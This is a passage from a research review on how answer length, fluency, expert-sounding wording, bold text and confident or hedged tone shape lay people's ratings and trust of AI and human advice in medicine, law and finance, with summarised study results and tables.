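An estimate of how much of the AI's lead came from length depends heavily on which coefficient the analyst uses. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the clinicians' coefficient implies that extending their replies to the length of the AI replies would add about 1.4 points, which is more than the whole gap of 0.9. The AI coefficient implies a gain of about 0.3. The first estimate is mostly guesswork because the clinicians wrote so few replies close to the AI's length.

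In a study of answers to questions about cancer, length predicted empathy ratings for some of the chatbot answers but not for the physicians' answers. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, had 45 people with a past or present cancer diagnosis rate answers by physicians and two early versions of Claude. For one set of Claude's answers, the researchers prompted it to identify the patient's emotion and then write an empathetic reply.

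| Source of answers | Average words | Average empathy (1–5) | Extra points per 100 words (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 100 | 2.01 | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |
| Claude V1 | 192 | 3.35 | 0.51 (0.24 to 0.78) |
| Claude V2 | 152 | 3.72 | 0.21 (−0.18 to 0.61) |
| Claude V2, emotion prompts | 187 | 4.11 | 0.69 (0.08 to 1.30) |

The last column shows the reported effect per word multiplied by 100. For Claude V1, the effect is 0.0051 points per word, or about half a point per 100 words. Length still explained only about 13% of the variation in ratings of Claude V1's answers, and 5% or less for the other three sources. The highest coefficient is also the least certain, because the answers written with the emotion prompts were all fairly similar in length.

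Length can't explain most of the difference in ratings between the physicians and Claude V1. Claude V1 wrote about 93 more words per answer, which would add 0.47 points if ratings rose with length as they did among its own answers, or 0.06 points if they rose as they did among the physicians' answers. The actual gap was 1.34 points. Claude V2 also got higher ratings than V1, even though its answers were shorter.

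Comparing answers by the same writer removes the differences between doctors and chatbots, but the questions still differ. A frightened patient may prompt a longer and more sympathetic reply. Expressing sympathy also takes words, so empathetic content could be the cause of an answer's length rather than its result. Experiments on warmth therefore need to account for length.

A more direct approach is to limit the length of the chatbot's replies. In *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions*, Luo, Warren and colleagues (2024) first found that ChatGPT wrote much more than the physicians at the Mayo Clinic, so they told it to be empathetic and to stay within 100 words. Its replies then averaged 104 words, and the physicians' averaged 78. Three men who had had prostate surgery compared the replies to 70 questions, and the majority found ChatGPT's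 more empathetic for about 73% of them. This suggests that a chatbot can seem more empathetic than physicians without writing four times as much. But the three men agreed with one another less often than chance would predict, so the percentage is weak evidence.

### A randomised test of explanation length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length in a randomised experiment. Across their two main experiments, 301 people in the US each read 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an old Google model, while others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

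The participants were in much the same position as lay raters, although the questions weren't requests for advice. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after seeing the AI's. With GPT-3.5's help they got 51% right, while GPT-3.5 itself got 52%. People who thought they knew a topic well were not significantly better at judging the AI's answers on it.

In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The other 179 took part in the test of length, which had nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. The short ones added a brief reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long ones had a median of 64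 to 115 words. No participant saw the same question twice.

Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The researchers tested these differences with Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, but not how large the effect is. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. The certainty wording also had a clear effect, with Bayes factors over 100 at every step.

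Long explanations made participants more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this ability by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

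The models wrote each version from scratch, so the short and long explanations could differ in content as well as length. For example, one exam question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered A, velocity. Its short, unsure explanation ended by naming D as the correct answer, while its long, unsure explanation eventually supported A. People's extra confidence in long explanations may therefore come partly from the content. Comparing no explanation with a short one is an even weaker test of length alone, because the short explanation also adds a reason.

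Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if the certainty wording matched the model's own confidence, which is the probability it internally assigned to its answer and which readers don't normally see. They used two cut-offs to assign "I am not sure" to low probabilities, "I am somewhat sure" to middling ones and "I am sure" to high ones. They then kept only the ratings in which the participant had happened to see the matching wording.

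The table gives the results. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability of being right and the actual share of right answers, so lower is better.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, participants, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, participants, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
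| Calibration error, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A few words that conveyed real information about the model's uncertainty helped participants judge its answers more than a paragraph of explanation. The figures for matched wording somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 were an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with the default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results. Although participants judged the AI's answers better, their own answers didn't improve, since they seldom knew what to put in place of a wrong one.

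### Are longer answers just more complete?

Patients can rate long answers as more complete than short ones even when a specialist finds them similarly complete. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery in Germany and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. GPT-4o's answers averaged 607 characters and the specialists' 262. An independent specialist who didn't know the source found the two sets similarly complete and accurate, but the 189 patients who rated the answers gave GPT-4o's 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the specialists' 3.4.

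One pair of answers shows how this can happen. A patient asked whether it was all right to take the antibiotic cefuroxime for an ear infection after the surgery. The specialist said yes, because although a bypass can reduce the absorption of medicines, cefuroxime should still work well enough. GPT-4o's answer was also yes, with advice about allergies, side effects, following the instructions and reporting unusual symptoms. It was longer but left out absorption, the one point specific to the surgery. Patients can't easily notice such an omission, as with the gallstone risk in Armbruster and colleagues' study.

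The patients' preference wasn't necessarily a mistake. On the easy and medium questions, the blinded specialist gave GPT-4o's answers top marks for overall quality more often (90% against 62% on the easy ones), so the longer answers may have had merits that the completeness score didn't capture. The patients' scale also combined completeness with satisfaction, so a high score could mean that they liked the answer rather than that they thought it was complete.

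Some details are worth the extra length, such as the one-sentence explanation in Raghunath and colleagues' study. To separate such detail from padding, a researcher could have experts count the distinct, relevant points in each answer, then compare ratings of answers that make the same points at different lengths.

### Does the effect level off?

Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity may lower satisfaction. If so, extra length should matter a good deal until an answer stops seeming curt, and much less after that. Their figures fit this idea fairly well. Satisfaction was about 0.12 standard deviations higher for each extra 100 characters in the clinicians' replies, but only 0.03 higher in the much longer AI replies. However, internal medicine clinicians wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters, and among those replies length had almost no association with satisfaction.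 That estimate rests on 78 ratings, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The patients in Vedder and colleagues' study rated length directly, on a scale where 1 meant far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 meant far too long. They gave the specialists' answers 2.4 and GPT-4o's 3.4. A straight line between the two ratings would put the ideal at about 470 characters, a short paragraph. Although the patients found GPT-4o's answers a bit long on average, 65% preferred them overall, while 19% preferred the specialists'.

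Other results suggest that the effect of length doesn't level off early. Even the short messages in Wood and colleagues' experiment ran to more than 200 words, and doubling their length still swayed the least knowledgeable students. In Chen and colleagues' study, ratings rose with length among Claude V1's answers, which already averaged 192 words, but hardly at all among the physicians' answers, which were shorter. The physicians' answers varied greatly in length, so a few very long ones could have hidden a rise among the shorter ones, but that wouldn't explain why Claude V1's ratings kept rising. Readers do start to object at some length, as the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study did.

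A study could test the effect of length by giving the same advice in, say, 30, 80, 200 and 400 words, adding only padding to the longer versions. The analyst should compare each length with the next rather than fit a straight line. Suppose the average ratings were 3.0, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.6. A straight line would show a gain of about 0.11 points per 100 words, even though ratings did not rise beyond 80 words.

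## Testing the effect of fluent and professional-sounding wording

Two answers of the same length can differ in how easy they are to read and how expert they sound. Expert wording is sometimes harder to read, as when "cephalalgia" is used for a headache. Psychologists have mostly studied ease of reading, while studies of AI advice have mostly compared styles that differ in both ways.

### How ease becomes a sign of truth

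According to the usual theory, easy reading affects belief in three steps. First, the reader feels that a text is easy to read. The reader then attributes this ease to the statement, although it may come from the print, the phrasing or having seen the statement before. Finally, the reader takes the ease as a sign that the statement is true.

Reber and Unkelbach's *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010) describes a 1999 experiment in which Reber and Schwarz changed only how legible statements were. Participants read statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" one at a time on a computer screen and judged each one true or false. Some statements contrasted strongly with the background and others only moderately. Participants chose "true" more often when the contrast was strong. But few of them are likely to have known where Osorno is, so they had little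 except a feeling to base their answer on.

Phrasing can have a similar effect. In a 2000 study, people found rhyming aphorisms more convincing than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, even if the reader knew at first that it was false. In a 1992 experiment, participants heard statements from a man and a woman and learned that everything one of them said was false. They later judged those false statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

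### When ease is a useful cue

Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is reasonable to trust statements that feel easy to process if most of the statements a person comes across are true. Suppose a quiz contains 200 claims, half of them true, and a player has seen 100 of them before, which makes those 100 feel easy. If 80 of the familiar claims are true, a player who trusts the easy claims will do well, because 80% of them are true, compared with 20% of the rest.

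Now suppose a language model rewrites all 200 claims in such smooth prose that they feel equally easy. Only half of the easy claims are now true, so ease no longer helps. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

odds that an easy claim is true = odds that any claim is true × (chance that a true claim feels easy ÷ chance that a false claim feels easy)

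When true and false claims are equally fluent, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the reader learns nothing from fluency beyond what they already knew about the source.

Reber and Unkelbach call a cue reliable if relying on it leads to correct judgements more than half the time. If a chatbot always writes smoothly and is right 90% of the time, its fluency is a reliable cue by this definition, because a reader who believed every fluent answer would be right 90% of the time. But a reader who ignored style and believed every answer would do equally well, and fluency would not help either reader tell the wrong 10% from the rest.

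How easy a reply is to read can mislead people when the writers differ in polish, as in Shekar and colleagues' study, where some of the doctors' replies contained misspellings. A reply may be easier to read because its writer had more time, even if it is no more accurate.

People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained one group with easy-to-read statements that were all obviously true and hard-to-read ones that were all obviously false. A second group saw the reverse. When both groups then judged statements whose truth was unclear, the second group believed the hard-to-read ones more often. They also applied what they had learned to statements made easy by repetition rather than by the contrast of the text. But participants could tell during training which statements were false, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's advice may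 never find out that it was wrong.

### Where the effect weakens

Fluency seems to matter most when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach cite a 2008 study in which fluent statements gained more credibility if they followed a series of less fluent ones. If AI advice works the same way, a polished answer will benefit more when the answers around it are clumsy than when they are also polished. Studies that mix chatbots' answers with hurried human replies may therefore overstate how much polish matters to someone who reads only chatbots' answers.

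A claim may also seem more credible when readers can easily think of reasons to believe it. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on this idea, with 128 and 135 participants. In the first, participants read six ambiguous headlines, three real and three fake, and gave either two or six reasons why each might be true, or why it might be false. Six reasons felt harder to find than two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility. The second experiment added a time limit for some participants and also found no reliable effect.

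The side participants argued for mattered much more. Those who gave reasons for believing the headlines rated them 4.92 out of 9 for credibility, compared with 3.65 for those who gave reasons against. People who found the headlines more familiar also tended to find them more credible.

These experiments are only a limited challenge to the theory. Participants found it hard to think of even two reasons (median difficulty 6.83 out of 9, against 8.00 for six reasons). The estimate from the first experiment is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of more than half a point. And a fluent chatbot answer usually supplies the reasons, so the reader doesn't have to think of any.

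### Legal advice that is harder to read

In one study, people who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4o's legal advice to lawyers' advice, even though GPT-4o's was harder to read. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 18 legal problems from GPT-4o and from three UK lawyers who specialised in traffic, planning or property law. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer. With the source hidden, 50 people gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' 6.74, and a replication with 78 people gave 7.08 and 6.82. When another group saw the source of each answer, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was not significant.

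GPT-4o's answers scored 72 on Lix, a formula based on sentence length and the share of long words, while the lawyers' scored 57. A score above 60 counts as very difficult. Greater length can't explain the preference either, because GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170.

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. One case shows how this could happen. A council had told a homeowner to replace a planned metal fence with a basic timber one. GPT-4o wrote that the decision "signifies non-compliance with local regulations", cited two sections of planning law and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, and listed exceptions such as conservation areas. GPT-4o's answer sounds official, but the lawyer's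 gives the homeowner grounds to question the council. The researchers didn't assess whether any of the advice was accurate.

In contrast, Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that readers judged authors less intelligent when they used needlessly long words. In one experiment, replacing simple words in application essays with longer synonyms made readers less willing to admit the applicants.

Both findings could be right, since readers may resent long words in a personal essay but expect them in legal advice, where technical terms can be necessary. The evidence for Oppenheimer's claim is stronger because the essays in his study differed mainly in vocabulary, whereas GPT-4o's answers and the lawyers' also differed in content, organisation and caution. Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers often hedge, while language models tend to sound decisive. Their participants may have liked the decisiveness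 and tolerated the complexity. Comparing two versions of the same legal advice, with Lix scores of 57 and 72, would help settle the question.

Professional wording may also matter when people act on legal advice outside experiments. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% of posts mentioned checking the advice with another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In about a fifth of cases, the user asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while it could still affect what they did.

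The researchers conclude that most users acted because the advice looked like a lawyer's and felt reassuring. The posts are weak evidence for this, because people may check advice without mentioning it and the coding scheme didn't record why users trusted what they read.

Many of these users also wanted lawyerly wording. In 77% of the posts, AI had drafted a letter or other document, and one user said that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving such a letter. A formal style is useful for getting a landlord's attention, but it doesn't protect users from errors. Another user described nearly failing to serve papers on a defendant because of a made-up court address.

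### The same financial advice in three styles

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) came closer to isolating style. They wrote advice for eight situations, such as whether to pay off a credit card or buy a laptop, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. They kept the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning the same across the three styles. The AI style was neutral and impersonal, the expert style used a measured first-person voice and tied the decision to long-term goals, and the forum style was chatty and drew on personal experience.

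Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice on ten seven-point scales. Some participants saw the correct source label, some a wrong one and some none. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Rating | Expert minus AI style, everyone | Expert minus AI style, no label | Forum minus AI style, everyone |
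| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to read and follow | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Clear reasoning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Fits the person's situation | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.15 (n.s.) |
| Acknowledges risks | −0.10 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.17 |
| Could cause financial harm | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Could mislead a novice | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Knowledgeable source | 0.20 | 0.17 (n.s.) | −0.19 |
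| High-quality advice | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Would trust it | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Would follow it | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.07 (n.s.) |

The expert style scored better than the AI style on nine of the ten ratings, counting lower scores for harm and misleadingness as better. The nine advantages ranged from 0.18 to 0.41 raw points. Eight of them also appeared among people who saw no label, so the word "expert" can't account for those eight.

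The forum style was as easy to read as the expert style, but participants thought its source knew less than the AI, and they were no more willing to trust or follow it. If ease of reading alone produced trust, the forum style should have done about as well as the expert style, so sounding knowledgeable seems to matter separately.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's companion paper on the same participants, shows that readability formulas can fail to reflect how easy a text feels. The AI and expert versions scored at nearly the same US school grade on a standard formula, 13.7 and 13.4, yet participants found the expert version clearly easier. The forum version scored almost six grades lower, but participants found it no easier than the expert one. The Lix scores in the legal study may therefore not reflect how hard the answers felt, which Schneiders and colleagues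 didn't ask participants.

In the companion paper, participants also ranked all three versions of advice for a new situation, and 47.4% put the expert style first, 29.1% the forum style and 23.5% the AI style. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

The results can't show which feature of the expert style helped, because voice, tone, framing, structure and the presentation of reasoning all changed together. Tying a decision to long-term goals might also count as better advice, not just better wording. Three annotators who didn't know the intended styles agreed that the recommendations and key facts matched across versions, but they flagged possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions.

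The study is also weak evidence of how real chatbots compare with real planners. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the AI versions under instructions to be neutral, while the researchers wrote the expert and forum versions. The AI versions contained no contractions, whereas a sample of ordinary AI answers on similar topics averaged more than one per 100 words. Participants may have rated the AI versions lower because they were unusually stiff. A chatbot could easily copy the expert style, and the results suggest that this would raise its ratings without improving its advice. The advice was sound and broadly the same in every version, so the study measures how much style inflates ratings but can't show whether an expert style makes bad advice harder to spot.

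### Bold text

Formatting can also make an answer look more professional, and reward models can give higher scores to answers with lists, as well as to those with jargon. Bold text appears to have a small effect on lay readers. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version was either accurate or contained deliberate errors, and key passages were either bold or plain. They ran the experiment with 338 students and again with 563 people recruited online.

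Bold text had no significant effect on trust in either experiment. The first was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, but the second puts any average difference at no more than about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy raised trust by 0.20 points in the second experiment. This effect was smaller among people who said they relied heavily on AI, and the estimate reached zero for those about half a point above average on a five-point reliance scale.

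These participants had the original instructions beside the AI's version, so they could check for errors, which lay raters usually can't do. The bold passages included the altered details, so the formatting may have made the text look more polished but also drawn attention to its mistakes. The trust measure also fit the question poorly, because in the second experiment three of its four items were about AI tools or their readiness to handle health data, and only one was about whether the output was accurate.

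### Fluent explanations of right and wrong diagnoses

A polished explanation has a much clearer effect than bold text, though the polish may not be the cause. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

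The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

More than half of both the 13-point gain and the 21-point loss appeared when people saw only the AI's prediction. Adding a written explanation to the prediction added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, nevertheless presents the full gain and loss as effects of the AI's fluency.

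Even those smaller figures reflect both wording and content, because the explanation gave reasons that the bare prediction lacked. For one harmless but irregular mole, the AI predicted melanoma and GPT-4V's explanation cited the different shapes of the two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had some reason to be persuaded. No group read the same reasons in clumsy prose, so the study can't show how much fluency contributed.

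Some evidence suggests that participants were bad at judging the explanations. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among low-quality examples. Smooth prose may have hidden the weak reasoning, but a bad heat map may also be less useful than a bad written explanation, which at least restates the diagnosis. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most.

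There were only two possible diagnoses, so when the AI was wrong, any fall in accuracy meant an equal rise in agreement with it. The explanation therefore increased agreement with wrong predictions by 1.7 points more than with right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It still improved overall accuracy because the AI was right 83% of the time. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the explanation would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

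## Testing the effect of a confident tone

The same advice can sound firm or hesitant without becoming much longer or harder to read. Psychologists have long studied how an adviser's confidence affects listeners. Most of their experiments used human advisers, but they help explain the mixed results for chatbots.

### Why it can make sense to follow the confident speaker

The confidence heuristic makes sense if people speak more confidently when they have better evidence. A group can then use one member's knowledge even if that member can't explain it.

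Suppose two friends must choose between two restaurants. One would pick the better restaurant 90% of the time, while the other can only guess and would be right 50% of the time. If the friend who knows more also sounds surer, following the surer friend leads to the better restaurant 90% of the time, compared with 70% if they toss a coin to decide whom to follow. If both friends sound equally sure regardless of what they know, their confidence doesn't help them decide whom to follow, and their success rate is again 70%.

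The speaker and listener also need to want the same outcome. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) give the example of a dealer who confidently promises that a used car will last at least five more years. The buyer has good reason to ignore this confidence, because the dealer profits from the sale.

The researchers tested the heuristic with pairs of students who did share an interest. In their first experiment, the partners imagined they were identifying a criminal. Both saw the same nine photographs, and each saw a different computer-made likeness of the suspect. One partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs, while the other's resembled none. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other the likenesses. Each partner earned 40p if both chose the right photograph, 20p if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they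 chose differently.

In the other two experiments, the partners judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. Some pairs in the third experiment could communicate only by instant message. The table shows how often the pairs agreed on the answer the stronger evidence supported.

| Experiment | Students | Agreed on that answer | Agreed on another answer | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
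| 1: faces | 56 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| 2: shapes | 82 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 3: shapes, in person or by message | 78 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

The rise to 61% for faces is more impressive than the result for shapes, where the effect looks largest, because many of the shape pairs would have agreed anyway. In a pilot study without discussion, people chose the right shape 91% of the time with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence, so both partners would have chosen it about 48% of the time without talking. For faces, the same calculation gives about 5%.

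Instant messages worked as well as conversation, which suggests that people can convey confidence without facial expressions or tone of voice. The pairs who typed seldom said how sure they were. Across the third experiment, the better-informed partner suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and partners who often went first got their way more often. A chatbot answers straight away whether or not it has good evidence, so its readers can't use this cue.

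Pulford and colleagues varied how much people knew but did not manipulate how they spoke. Their results show that knowledge can pass from one partner to the other, but the better-informed partners may also have given better reasons or been less willing to give way. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers have to script how confident each speaker sounds.

### When confidence backfires

According to the rival calibration hypothesis, people value confidence only when it matches accuracy. If so, a confident adviser should lose more credibility than a hesitant one for the same mistake.

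Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested both ideas in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013). In their first experiment, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five, and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each estimate.

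Confident advisers who were right scored 4.00 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.67 for hesitant advisers who were right. But when advisers' errors were plain to see, overconfidence lowered their credibility, with confident advisers scoring 2.23 and hesitant ones 2.84.

A second experiment with 377 people varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one of the two lottery tickets they could win at most on each photograph. The table shows how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

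| Feedback | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, participants almost completely adopted a confident adviser's estimates, whether the estimates were right or wrong. The adviser's confidence also made them less interested in checking. When participants had to pay for feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant adviser. A confident tone can therefore make people more likely to believe an error and less likely to discover it.

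When feedback had a price, people in the experiment followed confident advisers more but didn't rate them as significantly more credible. A study that collects only ratings could therefore miss part of how tone affects what people do.

People who ask a chatbot about health, law or money usually can't find out quickly whether the answer was right, unless they pay someone such as a lawyer to check it. A headache may go away whatever the patient does, so bad advice can seem to have worked. A tenant may wait months for a court's decision and still not know whether a different letter would have changed it. The harm from bad pension advice can take decades to appear. Lay raters usually score an answer before they learn whether it was right, if they ever do. On this evidence, they should be more likely to follow the confidence heuristic than to judge calibration.

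### Confident wording in AI answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides early evidence that an assertive tone can hide an AI's mistakes. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

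The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without either instruction, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious tone seems to have made correct statements look doubtful.

However, the instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, and models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally. Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of their main comparison, but they couldn't remove the other differences. They also set the standard of correctness themselves, knowing what they were testing. Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), but a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good.

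Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to using matched pairs in a medical experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers, half of them wrong, that Microsoft's AI search tool, Copilot in Bing, had written in 2023. One group saw the answers without hedges, while the other two saw half the answers begin with a hedge. The hedges were in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer was the same for all three groups.

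A first-person hedge lowered participants' confidence in the AI's answer from 3.88 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, and an impersonal hedge lowered it from 3.95 to 3.65. These differences of 0.44 and 0.30 points estimate fairly well how much confident wording inflates a rating. They may be slightly too high, because adding each hedge also removed the plain "Yes" or "No" that opened the confident version.

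The groups also differed in how often they agreed with the AI and how often they got the right answer.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The people without AI answers did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time and most of these people searched the internet. An exploratory analysis suggests that the group whose AI answers had first-person hedges did better than the group whose answers had no hedges because they relied less on wrong answers, though they still relied on some.

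The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. Participants reported searching the internet more often after a first-person hedge (34% of the time, against 23% otherwise). But they were nearly as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But* concludes that the wording of a hedge matters, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When Kim, Liao and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, impersonal hedges cut agreement by 14 percentage points and first-person hedges by only 6.

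Other ways of showing uncertainty can even increase agreement with the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions and showed the AI's uncertainty beside its answers. Colouring the words it was least certain of made participants agree with it more, perhaps because the uncoloured words seemed reliable. A diagram of the uncertainty in each reasoning step made them check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy.

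### Plain wording against emphatic wording

Comparing a confident answer with a hedged one can't show whether confidence raises ratings or hedging lowers them. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, included a plain version between the two. Each of their 304 US participants judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, and rated their belief in each from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response.

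The responses combined three levels of confidence with two levels of detail. Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones contained expressions of certainty such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. Brief responses had one source and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics.

Participants moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Compared with hedged wording, plain wording roughly doubled the odds that they changed sides, while emphatic wording had no significant effect. The 2.4-point difference between plain and emphatic wording is only about twice its standard error, so it is borderline evidence that emphasis makes an answer less persuasive. The study found no evidence that adding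 "undoubtedly" makes a plain answer more persuasive.

Among hedged responses, the detailed ones moved beliefs about 3.7 points further than the brief ones and more than doubled the odds of changing sides. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and confidence. The detailed responses contained more sources and statistics, so this is not evidence that padding makes a response more persuasive.

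The AI's responses to the factual claims were always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. As participants moved towards the AI's answers, the share of correct judgements on these claims rose from 63% to 80%. The improvement was smaller when the AI hedged.

The results suggest that studies of tone should include a plain version. Steyvers and colleagues' test of length did not have one, because all nine kinds of explanation stated how sure the AI was. The language model in Wu and colleagues' study normally wrote without hedges, so its ordinary style was the most persuasive one tested.

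### Confidence labels and correctness

In a much larger experiment, marking an answer as high-confidence raised its perceived accuracy about as much as being correct did. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US chatbot users one screenshot of an AI answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The correct drug answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gave 500 mg.

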